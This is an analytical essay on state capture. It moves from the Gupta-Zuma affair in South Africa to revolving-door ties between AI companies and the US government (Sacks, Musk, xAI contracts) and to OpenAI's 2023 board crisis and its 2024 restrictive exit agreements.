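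On 9 December 2015 Zuma dismissed his finance minister, Nhlanhla Nene, and replaced him with Des van Rooyen, a little-known member of parliament. The currency fell, and within five days Zuma, under mounting pressure, replaced van Rooyen with Pravin Gordhan, a former finance minister. The president may choose his ministers, so an outsider could still see this as just a bad appointment. That changed in March 2016, when the deputy finance minister, Mcebisi Jonas, said that the Guptas had offered him Nene's job before Nene lost it. *Theoretical analysis of state capture and its manifestation as a governance problem* (Dassah, 2018) gives the alleged terms as R600,000 in cash and a promise of R600 million.

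Others then came forward with accounts of events more than five years old. Vytjie Mentor, a former member of parliament, said the Guptas had offered her a ministry in 2010. Themba Maseko, a former head of government communications, said they had pressed him to direct state advertising to their newspaper, and that he lost his post after he refused.

Two further signs appeared in 2016. When South Africa's large banks closed the accounts of Gupta companies, the cabinet intervened on the companies' side. Thuli Madonsela, the Public Protector (the national ombudswoman), regarded this intervention as unprecedented. The Guptas' main company, Oakbay, hired Bell Pottinger, a London public relations firm whose campaign blamed "white monopoly capital" for the country's inequality.

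That slogan shows how hard the evidence was to interpret at the time. Government speakers had used the phrase since 2014, according to *Betrayal of the Promise* (Bhorat, Buthelezi and colleagues, 2017), a study by academics from several South African universities. The phrase also described a real grievance. Thabo Mbeki, Zuma's predecessor, had told the governing African National Congress (ANC) in 2007 that black South Africans owned only about 12 per cent of the economy. Zuma's government openly aimed to use state purchasing to create black-owned industrial companies, so a contract for a new, politically connected firm could be the policy working as intended.

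Bhorat and colleagues report that bidders who would not deal with the network's brokers lost contracts even when they had better black-empowerment credentials and lower prices. If the aim had been to build up black-owned business, those bidders should have won. Using this test to tell capture from genuine empowerment policy requires the losing bids, which outsiders often cannot get.

### What took phone records, leaks and testimony

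Madonsela signed her report, *State of Capture*, on 14 October 2016. She had acted on complaints from an order of Catholic priests, the leader of the opposition and an anonymous person. Unlike the press, she could compel evidence. According to Dassah's summary, the report found that van Rooyen had been in the Guptas' neighbourhood at least seven times before his appointment, including on the day Zuma announced it.

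She also documented how Eskom, the state electricity company, had paid about R660 million in advance to Tegeta, a Gupta-linked coal supplier. Journalists had reported the prepayment some months earlier, but buyers sometimes prepay to secure a scarce input. Her inquiry found that this money served only to help Tegeta buy the shares of the company that owned the Optimum coal mine, another Eskom supplier.

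From late May 2017, news organisations published stories from a huge leak of Gupta emails. The emails showed that money from the Free State dairy project had helped pay for the 2013 wedding, and that a Chinese manufacturer that had sold locomotives to Transnet, the state freight company, had paid a Gupta associate. They also gave details of Bell Pottinger's work. A separate inquiry heard only in 2018 that the consultancy Bain had planned changes to the revenue service with Moyane before he was appointed to run it. The final part of the Zondo commission's report, which dealt with the domestic intelligence agency, did not come out until 2022. Zuma's allies allegedly used the agency against his political opponents, as DW reports.

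| Event | When it happened | When outsiders could know |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches to Maseko and Mentor | 2010–2011 | March 2016, when they spoke out |
| Landing at Waterkloof | April 2013 | At once |
| Free State dairy project | From 2012 | 2013 for the payments, 2017 for the link to the wedding |
| Transnet's locomotive contracts | March 2014 | 2014 for the contracts, 2017 for the side payments |
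| Turnover at the revenue service | From September 2014 | At once for the departures, 2018 for Bain's early role |
| Offer to Jonas | October 2015 | March 2016 |
| Dismissal of Nene | December 2015 | At once |
| Bell Pottinger's campaign | From January 2016 | 2016 for the contract, 2017 for much of the detail |
| Eskom's prepayment to Tegeta | April 2016 | Mid-2016 for the payment, late 2016 for its purpose |
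| Alleged misuse of the intelligence agency | During Zuma's presidency | Mostly after he left office |

In most of these cases the public soon learned that something had happened, but not why or who had gained until much later. But the approaches to individual officials stayed hidden until somebody talked. An early-warning system that requires proof of purpose would have raised its first alarm in 2016, about six years after the network began operating.

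Even so, outsiders in 2017 could infer a great deal from public facts. Bhorat and colleagues built their case largely from published material and launched it on 25 May 2017 (University of Cape Town, *Just published*, 2017), only days before the email stories began. The South African Council of Churches reached similar conclusions by taking confidential statements from people caught up in the affair. But both had Madonsela's findings to work from, so their work doesn't show how well outsiders could have read the signs in 2013.

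### What it means to repurpose an institution

Bhorat and colleagues thought "corruption" was too weak a word for what they were describing. They defined repurposing as an organised process that changes how a state institution is structured, governed, managed and funded, so that it serves a purpose other than its formal mandate. That purpose is both to make money and to hold on to power, which means protecting allies, keeping a political coalition together and justifying it all publicly.

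Repurposing an institution changes what it does for everyone, whereas administrative corruption bends a rule for one client. A repurposed institution may keep its name, its founding law and most of its staff. Under Moyane, for example, the revenue service went on collecting taxes, but a reorganisation broke up the unit that dealt with the largest taxpayers, and experienced investigators left.

Control of the National Treasury offered the network more power than control of many other institutions. According to Bhorat and colleagues, the Treasury housed the office that regulated state purchasing and the Financial Intelligence Centre, which tracks illicit money. It also controlled the guarantees that let state companies borrow from private lenders without parliamentary oversight. Whoever ran it could therefore influence who won contracts, who noticed suspicious payments and how much the state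 companies could borrow. They argue that the network turned to the Treasury after it had replaced independent police and intelligence officers and redirected purchasing at the state companies. If they are right about the order, the removal of investigators was a warning that the network would try to take over more powerful institutions.

New managers also reorganise public bodies for good reasons, so a reorganisation alone is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence when the people who leave had refused improper requests or were investigating the new managers' allies. Bhorat and colleagues list Jonas, Mentor, Gordhan and Maseko among the officials whom the network removed, transferred or pressured for resisting. Outsiders could not see this pattern in Maseko's case in 2011 because they did not know what he had refused.

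The study has weaknesses as a guide to early signs. It names four public moments that marked the new era, starting with the police killing of striking miners at Marikana in August 2012. That was a grave failure of the state, but it is hard to see how it pointed to the Guptas. The study also said that the cabinet reshuffle of March 2017, in which Zuma removed Gordhan and Jonas, had made final control of the Treasury possible. Zuma was out of office within a year, which supported the study's own observation that such an arrangement is very difficult to consolidate in a relatively open democracy.

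### The six signs against the sequence

Saunders and Malone published their list of six indicators for International IDEA in 2025, so nobody in South Africa had it while Zuma was president. Some of the indicators work much better than others when applied to the sequence of events.

**Close relations between the state and business** were the first sign, visible from the start of Zuma's presidency in his friendship with the Guptas and his son's partnership with them. This was weak evidence on its own. Saunders and Malone use a stricter version of the sign, in which a public body regularly favours one business without enough benefit to the public. That version appeared in about 2013, with the newspaper sponsorships and the dairy project.

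**State action contrary to the public interest** was also visible in 2013, at Waterkloof. The landing did little harm compared with what followed, but it showed that somebody could get officials to set aside a security rule for one family. The larger examples, such as Eskom's prepayment, became clear only in 2016 or later.

**Nepotism**, in the guide's sense, covers relatives and allies in key positions. Zuma's daughter Thuthukile was a clear example when she became chief of staff at a ministry in 2014, aged 25, but her post had little to do with the Guptas. Duduzane Zuma, who mattered far more, held no public office. The allies in key positions sat on the boards of state companies. Their appointments were public, but their ties to the Guptas often weren't. Madonsela found in 2016 that Eskom's board had no mechanism for managing conflicts of interest.

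**Unlawful or unprincipled public action**, by which Saunders and Malone mean the misuse of office to protect one's own power, became visible from late 2014, as investigators were suspended. It was probably the most useful of the six indicators because it appeared before the attempt to capture the Treasury and courts could test it. In September 2016, the Constitutional Court ruled that the minister had no power to suspend McBride as he had.

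**Manipulative foreign influence** fits this case poorly. The Guptas had lived in the country for over twenty years, and Bell Pottinger was a foreign firm working for a local client. The closest example is the government's plan to buy nuclear power stations, for which it signed an agreement with Russia in 2014. Nene later testified that he lost his job because he would not support that deal. A High Court set the agreement aside in April 2017. It remains uncertain how far Russia influenced South African decisions beyond aggressive salesmanship.

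**Control over constitutional change** never appeared. In 2009 the ANC fell just short of the two-thirds majority it needed to amend the constitution alone, and in 2014 it fell further short. Zuma's allies didn't need an amendment, because the existing constitution already let the president choose ministers, and ministers influenced the boards of state companies. An observer watching only for a rewritten constitution would have missed the capture.

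The list does not separate out the most telling sign in the sequence. Jonas said that a private family told him about a change of finance minister about six weeks before it happened. Lobbyists often guess at appointments and ministers leak them, but in an accountable government a company rarely offers somebody a cabinet post, and it is rarer still for the vacancy to follow. In the terms used earlier, this sign has a high likelihood ratio. However, the public learned of it only because Jonas was willing to describe a private meeting.

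### How South Africans stopped it

No single institution was enough. Journalists kept the story going for years, and some were harassed for it. In mid-2017, after the emails came out, pro-Gupta activists demonstrated outside an editor's home and assaulted a journalist there. A court ordered them to stop intimidating reporters. This open pressure came late, once exposure had become a serious threat.

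The courts forced Zuma to appoint a commission of inquiry. In March 2016, in a case about public money spent on Zuma's private home, the Constitutional Court held that the Public Protector's remedies are binding unless a court sets them aside. Seven months later, Madonsela, the Public Protector, required Zuma to appoint a commission within 30 days, under a judge chosen by the Chief Justice so that Zuma would not pick his own investigator. Zuma first tried to stop the report's publication and then challenged the remedy in court. He lost in December 2017 and appointed the commission, led by Zondo, in January 2018, more than a year late. Madonsela had wanted the commission to finish in 180 days, but it took over four years.

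Parliament was a weaker check on Zuma, who survived a secret vote of no confidence in August 2017 by 198 votes to 177. His own party, the ANC, removed him. It had lost control of Johannesburg and Pretoria in the 2016 local elections, which gave its members a reason to think about their own futures. In December 2017 they elected Cyril Ramaphosa as party leader over a candidate Zuma supported, by a margin of 179 votes out of about 4,700. The party forced Zuma to resign the presidency in February 2018, a month after he had set up the state capture commission. Malay Mail says the party did this to limit the damage to itself.

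If the other side had received 90 more votes, the same evidence might have led to a much slower inquiry or none. The checks worked, but only narrowly, and wrongdoing has been exposed more consistently than it has been punished. The Constitutional Court sent Zuma to prison in 2021 for refusing to appear before the commission, not for anything the commission investigated. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates declined to extradite two of the Gupta brothers.

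### How far the comparison goes

South Africa is a single case, and observers study it because capture did happen there, so it cannot show how often the same signs appear in countries where no capture follows. The list of signs is also not independent of the case, because Saunders and Malone cite Bhorat and colleagues to explain what capture is, though they illustrate the six signs with examples from Asia and the Pacific.

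The meaning of the term also shifted. The Conversation's *State capture in South Africa* observes that South Africans use "state capture" for what people elsewhere call kleptocracy, or rule by thieves. Much of the South African evidence concerns contracts and appointments, whereas the post-communist surveys asked mainly about firms that bought laws, decrees and court rulings. Some South Africans objected to the label, and Dassah reports a politician's argument that capture requires control of all three branches of the state. By that standard it never happened, because the courts clearly stayed independent. But the standard is too strict for early warning, since once the courts were captured, nobody would be left to act on the warning.

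The Guptas' power also depended on Zuma. Once he had lost his party's support, the family left the country and its influence over appointments ended. Some AI developers may come to supply technology that the state cannot easily replace. Such a company would not need an ally in the presidency and could keep its influence when the president changed.

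## Company people in public office: David Sacks, Elon Musk and the revolving door

In the United States, people from AI companies and the firms that invest in them have entered government openly, with official titles and sometimes published ethics documents, whereas the Guptas' alleged offer of a ministry to Mcebisi Jonas came in a private meeting. Outsiders can see such an appointment immediately, but they can seldom tell whether it changed a public decision. Researchers have tried to measure such effects in older industries, mainly lobbying and finance.

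### What the revolving door changes

Lobbyists sell both knowledge of how government works and personal access to the people who run it, and clients pay for both together. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated the two by tracking how the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator changed when that senator left office. A lobbyist in that position loses a contact but keeps the same knowledge. Revenue fell immediately by an average of 24 per cent and stayed lower, and the fall was larger when the senator had been more senior.

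A passage of the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) reports the same sharp drop in revenue for the few senators who left unexpectedly, which suggests that lobbyists weren't just winding down ahead of a planned retirement. So about a quarter of the revenue depended on one relationship. Some of the rest may also have paid for connections rather than expertise, since former staffers usually know other people in Congress. The study measured what clients would pay for access, which may differ from what access got them.

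*Does Political Influence Distort Banking Regulation?*, by Papadimitri, Pasiouras and colleagues, examines regulators' enforcement actions using 376,358 quarterly observations of American commercial banks from 2000 to 2015. About 5 per cent of the observations came from banks whose parent company operated in the home state of a politician who chaired the Senate or House committee on banking. A bank had roughly a 0.5 per cent chance in any quarter of a severe enforcement action, such as an order to stop an unsafe practice. The chance was 0.1 percentage points lower for banks with this connection, a reduction of almost 20 per cent. There was no such reduction for minor penalties.

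The result held when the researchers controlled for the banks' own lobbying and when they excluded New York, California and North Carolina, the main banking states. But it is evidence about political influence in general rather than the revolving door specifically, because these banks didn't need to hire anyone. Nobody observed a committee chair calling a regulator. Regulators may have held back just because the chair oversees their agency, which would be what Pettit calls standby control.

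*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The lawyers worked on 284 civil cases over false accounting between 1990 and 2007, and 103 of them had left for private law firms by the end of the data collection. If those who left had been currying favour with future employers, their cases should have ended more leniently, but the study's evidence points the other way.

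The researchers measured toughness by the damages a lawyer collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally. Lawyers who later joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for specialisation in this defence work, rather than one in the middle of the range, was associated with 28 per cent more in damages, a 6.8 per cent rise in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent rise in the likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

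This makes sense if the law firms were hiring for skill, because a lawyer proves skill by winning hard cases. It doesn't if a firm is hiring for contacts, and deHaan and colleagues did find weaker enforcement, on some measures, among future specialists who worked in Washington or joined firms with many former SEC staff. The effect of a future job on an official's conduct therefore depends on what the employer wants from the official.

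The SEC does not release data on companies it investigated but never charged, so a lawyer who quietly dropped a case would not appear in the study. Michael Smallberg, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, told The New York Times that he accepted the findings but doubted that any single study could track every way the revolving door might affect the agency. The study also left out rule-making, a serious gap for AI, where many contested decisions concern rules that nobody has written yet.

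### David Sacks and his waivers

David Sacks is a venture capitalist who co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures and co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast popular with technology investors. Donald Trump chose him in December 2024 as the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a post usually called "czar". Sacks served without pay as a special government employee, a legal category for outside experts who may work up to 130 days in any 365-day period.

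In May 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren described the arrangement in a letter to the Office of Government Ethics (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She cited press reports that the White House had scaled the job back because Sacks did not want to give up Craft or go through confirmation. Sacks had said he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. Half of the roughly 260 working days in a year is 130, which is the legal limit. By September, Senator Warren's office (2025) was investigating whether he had exceeded it.

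American law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the official who appoints them can waive this rule if the financial interest seems too small to affect their service. According to the New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), Sacks received two such waivers in March 2025, one for crypto and one for AI.

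The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the White House counsel as saying that the crypto waiver covered any conflict over "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". This allowed Sacks to work on rules for the whole industry while he owned part of it. He and Craft had already sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, of which at least $85 million was his. His remaining stakes in private crypto companies made up less than 3.8 per cent of his investment assets, and the White House judged these stakes "not so substantial" as to affect his work.

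That test depends on the percentage of an adviser's investments, not the dollar amount. For a hypothetical adviser with $1 billion in investments, 3.8 per cent would be $38 million. The public could not check the percentage because Sacks's financial disclosure form was confidential. The law required the White House to consult the Office of Government Ethics, but Trump had dismissed that office's director a month earlier, and the final decision belonged to the White House.

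On AI, Sacks gave up more of the holdings directly tied to frontier developers. Citing a memo the White House had just posted, Axios (2025) reported in June that he was selling his stakes in companies such as xAI and Meta. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public (2025). Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told the broadcaster that his waivers were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis.

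The figure of 400 probably overstates the conflict of interest, because by 2025 almost any software start-up could claim some tie to AI. A few large stakes matter more. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by the watchdog Revolving Door Project, lists Craft's investments in the defence contractor Anduril and the AI coding company Replit, both of which stood to gain from wider use of AI.

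Sacks chaired the president's working group on digital assets and helped write the administration's AI plan of July 2025. According to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025), he also urged senators to drop new limits on chip exports from the annual defence bill. Congress left the limits out that December. Nvidia, which designs the chips, had opposed them, while Microsoft and Anthropic had supported them, so Sacks sided with a chip company against a frontier developer on one of the largest questions he dealt with.

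The usual defence of such appointments is that government needs people who understand the industry, and research gives this some support. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in outcomes between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. Papadimitri and colleagues cite banking research that found regulators hire more people from the private sector, and lose more to it, when enforcement is intense. But this defence justifies hiring an investor more than it justifies letting him keep his investments. A lawyer who leaves a law firm for the SEC does not usually own stakes in the firm's clients. Sacks's defenders can fairly reply that stakes in private companies are hard to sell quickly and that forced sales would keep experienced investors out of government. The White House could have addressed this by publishing his remaining stakes and barring him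 from matters where they were large.

Sacks left the post on 26 March 2026, saying his time as a special government employee had run out, Reuters reported. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Its members include Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). Reuters noted that Sacks could now make recommendations on technology well beyond AI.

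Sacks continued to influence AI policy after he gave up his post. In May 2026 the White House, alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model, considered a 90-day review of frontier models before release. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, reports that Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was far too long and could let China catch up. Trump already cared a great deal about the race with China, so he might have weakened it without them. Even so, day limits and waivers apply to a post, and Sacks kept his access after leaving his. An observer who tracked only office-holders would have stopped tracking him two months before one of the more important AI decisions of the year.

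Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found a filing that named the president and the chief operating officer of Sacks's firm, Craft, as two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation. Craft replied that it does not fund the group and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The group has repeated Sacks's argument that AI companies calling for a coordinated slowdown are seeking "regulatory capture". If Sacks serves a private interest, it is not that of the frontier developers as a bloc.

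### Elon Musk and xAI

Elon Musk was much closer to the case that worries critics, because he ran a frontier AI developer while working in the White House. He owned xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and had been the largest known donor in the 2024 election. From January 2025 he was the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump created to cut spending and staff. Like Sacks, he was an unpaid special government employee.

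Outsiders could not easily tell what authority Musk had. He and Trump spoke as if he led DOGE, but in February a White House official told a court that he was only a senior adviser with no power to make decisions himself. Asked about conflicts of interest, the White House press secretary said Musk would excuse himself from any that came up. In most offices, someone other than the official decides whether a conflict exists. In March a federal judge found that Musk had probably exercised powers that the Constitution reserves for properly appointed officers, but an appeals court suspended the ruling ten days later.

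DOGE's staff gained access to systems at the Treasury, the Social Security Administration and other agencies, including some that held data xAI's competitors could not see. In May, unnamed officials told reporters that DOGE was using a version of Grok to analyse government data and had encouraged its use at the Department of Homeland Security, which denied this. If the account is accurate, Musk's team was testing and promoting his product inside government.

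A second episode came in February 2025, when Musk posted "CFPB RIP" as DOGE moved into the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. His social network X, which xAI bought the following month, had recently announced a payment service of the kind the bureau supervised. Many Republicans had wanted to close the bureau long before X planned to handle payments. That is a reasonable innocent explanation for the policy, but it does not explain why Musk took part despite his business interest in the bureau's work.

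xAI's contracts are easier to compare with those of its rivals. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave four developers agreements with the same ceiling. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, then agreed nearly free access to each company's models.

| Developer | Pentagon agreement | GSA price per agency |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $200 million, June 2025 | $1 for one year |
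| Anthropic | Up to $200 million, July 2025 | $1 for one year |
| Google | Up to $200 million, July 2025 | $0.47, through 2026 |
| xAI | Up to $200 million, July 2025 | $0.42 for 18 months |

xAI received a quarter of the Pentagon's $800 million ceiling, the same as each of the other companies, so the share-of-preferences measure described earlier would show no favour. The way xAI was selected looks more doubtful, and the measure would not detect whether xAI had met a lower standard than the others. A former Pentagon AI official told NBC News that nobody had discussed xAI for the programme before he left in March 2025. The agreement came about a week after Grok had praised Hitler in public posts, for which xAI apologised. In August, *Wired* published an internal GSA email telling staff to put xAI back on a list of approved suppliers quickly, at the White House's request.

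The dates complicate this suspicion. Musk left government on 30 May, and within a week he and Trump were insulting each other in public. Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. The Pentagon signed with xAI on 14 July, while the two were still quarrelling, so personal favour from the president is unlikely to explain the agreement. Officials may have wanted a fourth supplier, or staff whom Musk had brought in may have helped. Settling this would require seeing the Pentagon's evaluation of the bids.

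Musk's access to Trump also did not help him against his main rival, OpenAI. The day after taking office, Trump stood beside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to announce Stargate, a data-centre venture for the company. Musk promptly attacked it online. In May Musk reportedly tried to stop an OpenAI project in Abu Dhabi unless it included xAI, but the project went ahead. Musk did gain access to government data and a chance to weaken agencies that supervised him, neither of which appears in a contract database. Trump's threat to cancel Musk's contracts, which ended their friendship, raises a different worry, because a president who can cancel contracts over a quarrel has power over the company. This is closer to what Kaufmann calls capture by the state.

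### From government into the companies

Former officials also join AI companies. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, the government body set up to test developers' models, joined Anthropic in 2025, as did Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in Joe Biden's White House. Joel Kaplan, who leads policy at Meta, was a deputy chief of staff to George W. Bush. Dina Powell McCormick, who became Meta's president in January 2026, was a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, is a former federal prosecutor. Rishi Sunak, who founded Britain's AI Safety Institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025.

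Some people hold company and government positions at the same time. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's head of product.

A list of names like this proves very little because it leaves out the people who didn't make such moves. deHaan and colleagues started with all the SEC lawyers who had worked on the cases they studied, so they could report that 31 per cent left for law firms. For AI, the nearest thing to such a dataset is the federal lobbying register, in which lobbyists must list the senior government and congressional jobs they held in the previous twenty years. The nonprofit OpenSecrets uses these filings to track the revolving door. A count from the register would include a Senate aide who now lobbies for Google but miss board members such as Nakasone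 and policy staff who never register as lobbyists.

The timing of a move is more informative. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues showed that a lobbyist's connection to a politician loses value when the politician leaves office. Kelly and Chhabra joined Anthropic after the administration they had served ended and their friends had left the White House, so Anthropic was probably paying mostly for their knowledge. Powell McCormick joined Meta while the president she had worked for was in office, so access may well have been part of her value, although her many years at Goldman Sachs would make her a plausible choice without it.

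Kelly's move is also a concern because her institute was meant to test the models of the company that later hired her. The SEC study is somewhat reassuring, because a tester who hopes for a job at a developer can impress it by finding real flaws. But SEC lawyers could show their skill in open court, while a government tester whose results stay confidential can show it mainly to the company, which makes leniency harder for outsiders to notice.

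### When access failed

Industry people in office and their allies sometimes lost fights over American AI policy, which is some evidence that they had not captured it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, although Sacks and much of the industry wanted them blocked. In the spring of 2026 there were signs that the White House itself was turning against its AI backers. It considered the 90-day review, and Reuters' *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported in June that Trump was looking at government stakes in AI firms.

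Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who had worked with Sacks, was leaving at the time. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Krishnan planned to start an outside institution for AI policy, so his departure doesn't necessarily mean he had lost an argument. Government stakes in AI companies are also ambiguous, because a government can use its shares to discipline a company, but profiting from the company's growth gives it a new reason not to regulate.

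Other evidence suggests that political staff held more power than the investors. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, as having run AI policy there for eight months. When Trump announced in September 2026 that he would appoint a new AI czar, Basu reported that Chamath Palihapitiya, another *All-In* host, was among the names under discussion. Trump instead picked Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

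But the break was smaller than it looked in May. The review came out weaker than planned, and by September Trump was calling fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax" on a call to the *All-In* conference. Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, thought the new post was an attempt to repair the industry's image and noted that the administration usually argued that developers could police themselves. A White House spokesman told Basu that Trump listens to many experts and that his being accessible to technology leaders has widened America's lead. The investors lost an appointment and a vote in Congress, but they largely got their way on the question that mattered most to them, which was whether the government would check models before release.

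In the same month, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI in a copyright case. Copyright owners argue that developers need permission to train models on their work, while developers argue that training is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without a licence. Trump publicly sided with the developers in July 2025, saying that a successful AI programme could not pay for every article it learned from and that China did not do so. The brief is consistent with a position he had held for over a year, so on its own it is weak evidence of a favour to OpenAI. Judges would still decide the case, and the copyright owners could respond to the brief in court.

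Trump's dismissal of Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, earlier in the same dispute is more worrying. He dismissed her in May 2025, the day after the office concluded that some commercial AI training went beyond fair use. Nobody has shown that an AI company asked for the dismissal, and Trump dismissed many officials that spring, including the Librarian of Congress, who had appointed Perlmutter. An appeals court let her return to work in September 2025 while she challenged her dismissal.

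## OpenAI from 2023 to 2025: the checks inside a company

From appointments, contracts and votes, outsiders can see only how a developer deals with the state. Staff and directors see much more, and if they can restrain the managers, the public has some protection even when officials are friendly to the company. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the best-documented test of whether such internal checks work. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, and the nonprofit's board stayed in charge of both.

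A dispute over who runs a company matters here because managers who answer to nobody inside the company can use its money and technology in politics as they like, and because staff will often be the first to know if the company has misled officials. Such a dispute is not in itself a sign of political power, since it doesn't usually involve a public decision.

### Four days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. In the announcement, which Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023) reproduces, the board called itself the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

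The board had the formal power to do this. Four of its six members voted to remove the other two, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The directors did not answer to shareholders, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, had no board seat.

But the board could not make anyone work for Altman's successor. Tasha McCauley, one of the four, testified in 2026 that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Microsoft announced that it had hired both men to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman returned four days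 after his removal, and three of the four directors who had voted against him, McCauley, Sutskever and Helen Toner, left the board.

Robert Dahl's definition of power is unusually easy to apply here because the board had announced its choice and then reversed it within days. In Dahl's sense, the staff and Microsoft had power over the board, and it came from things the board did not control. OpenAI's value lay mostly in its researchers, who could leave, and the company depended on Microsoft for computing resources. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have failed if the company had collapsed.

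The best innocent explanation is that the board handled the dismissal badly and the staff sincerely objected. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board, interviewing dozens of witnesses and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board acted within its "broad discretion" but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than worries about product safety, and found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

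The review is useful evidence of how the board acted, but OpenAI published only a summary, and WilmerHale reported to a committee of directors who owed their positions to the settlement that brought Altman back. WilmerHale also accepted that the board was entitled to dismiss Altman, which is a separate question from whether his conduct required it.

The detailed case for the dismissal became public only in spring 2026, when a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk came to trial. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for directors of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, RTÉ reported. Mira Murati, the former technology chief, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley described growing doubts about whether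 the nonprofit was exercising meaningful oversight. Altman told the court there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported.

Sutskever also put his own stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, which shows how much money the people best placed to restrain a developer can have at risk if they damage it. He left the company in 2024, so the figure doesn't measure what he stood to lose in 2023.

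OpenAI's staff had no formal vote but in practice had more say than the board, so the company was not simply a private government in Elizabeth Anderson's sense. The staff's threat to leave, the kind of check Tyler Cowen relied on in his reply to Anderson, was effective, but it helped the chief executive against the directors who were supposed to supervise him. The people the nonprofit existed to benefit could not make a comparable threat.

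### The exit agreements

OpenAI, in turn, had power over employees who left. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a general release, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Vested equity is the stake an employee has already earned, and it often makes up most of a technology worker's pay.

The agreements combined several terms:

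- The employee had 60 days to sign or lose the vested equity, under the wording of the separation letter. Gizmodo reported that some employees got only a week.
- The employee promised never to criticise OpenAI, for life.
- The employee could not reveal that the agreement existed.

Vox also reported that OpenAI could exclude former employees from its organised share sales. Because OpenAI was a private company, these sales were the main way to turn equity into cash, so former employees had a reason to stay on good terms with management even if OpenAI never cancelled their equity.

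The secrecy clause mattered most for early warning because anyone who signed could not tell outsiders why they were silent. A researcher's silence about safety could mean either that they had no concerns or that a contract barred them from speaking. The arrangement became public largely because Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to sign, even though he said his equity made up most of his family's wealth.

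Altman apologised within a day of the first report. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. The blogger Hasnain quotes the message from Vox.

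Vox then published documents that made these accounts harder to believe. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the threat. Business Insider reported that on 10 April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation papers for the company that held the employees' equity. Those papers gave it the power to take equity back. Executives do sign long documents without reading them, but that explains Altman's signature better than Kwon's. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later declared in a court filing that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov had seen the company from inside, but by then he worked for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

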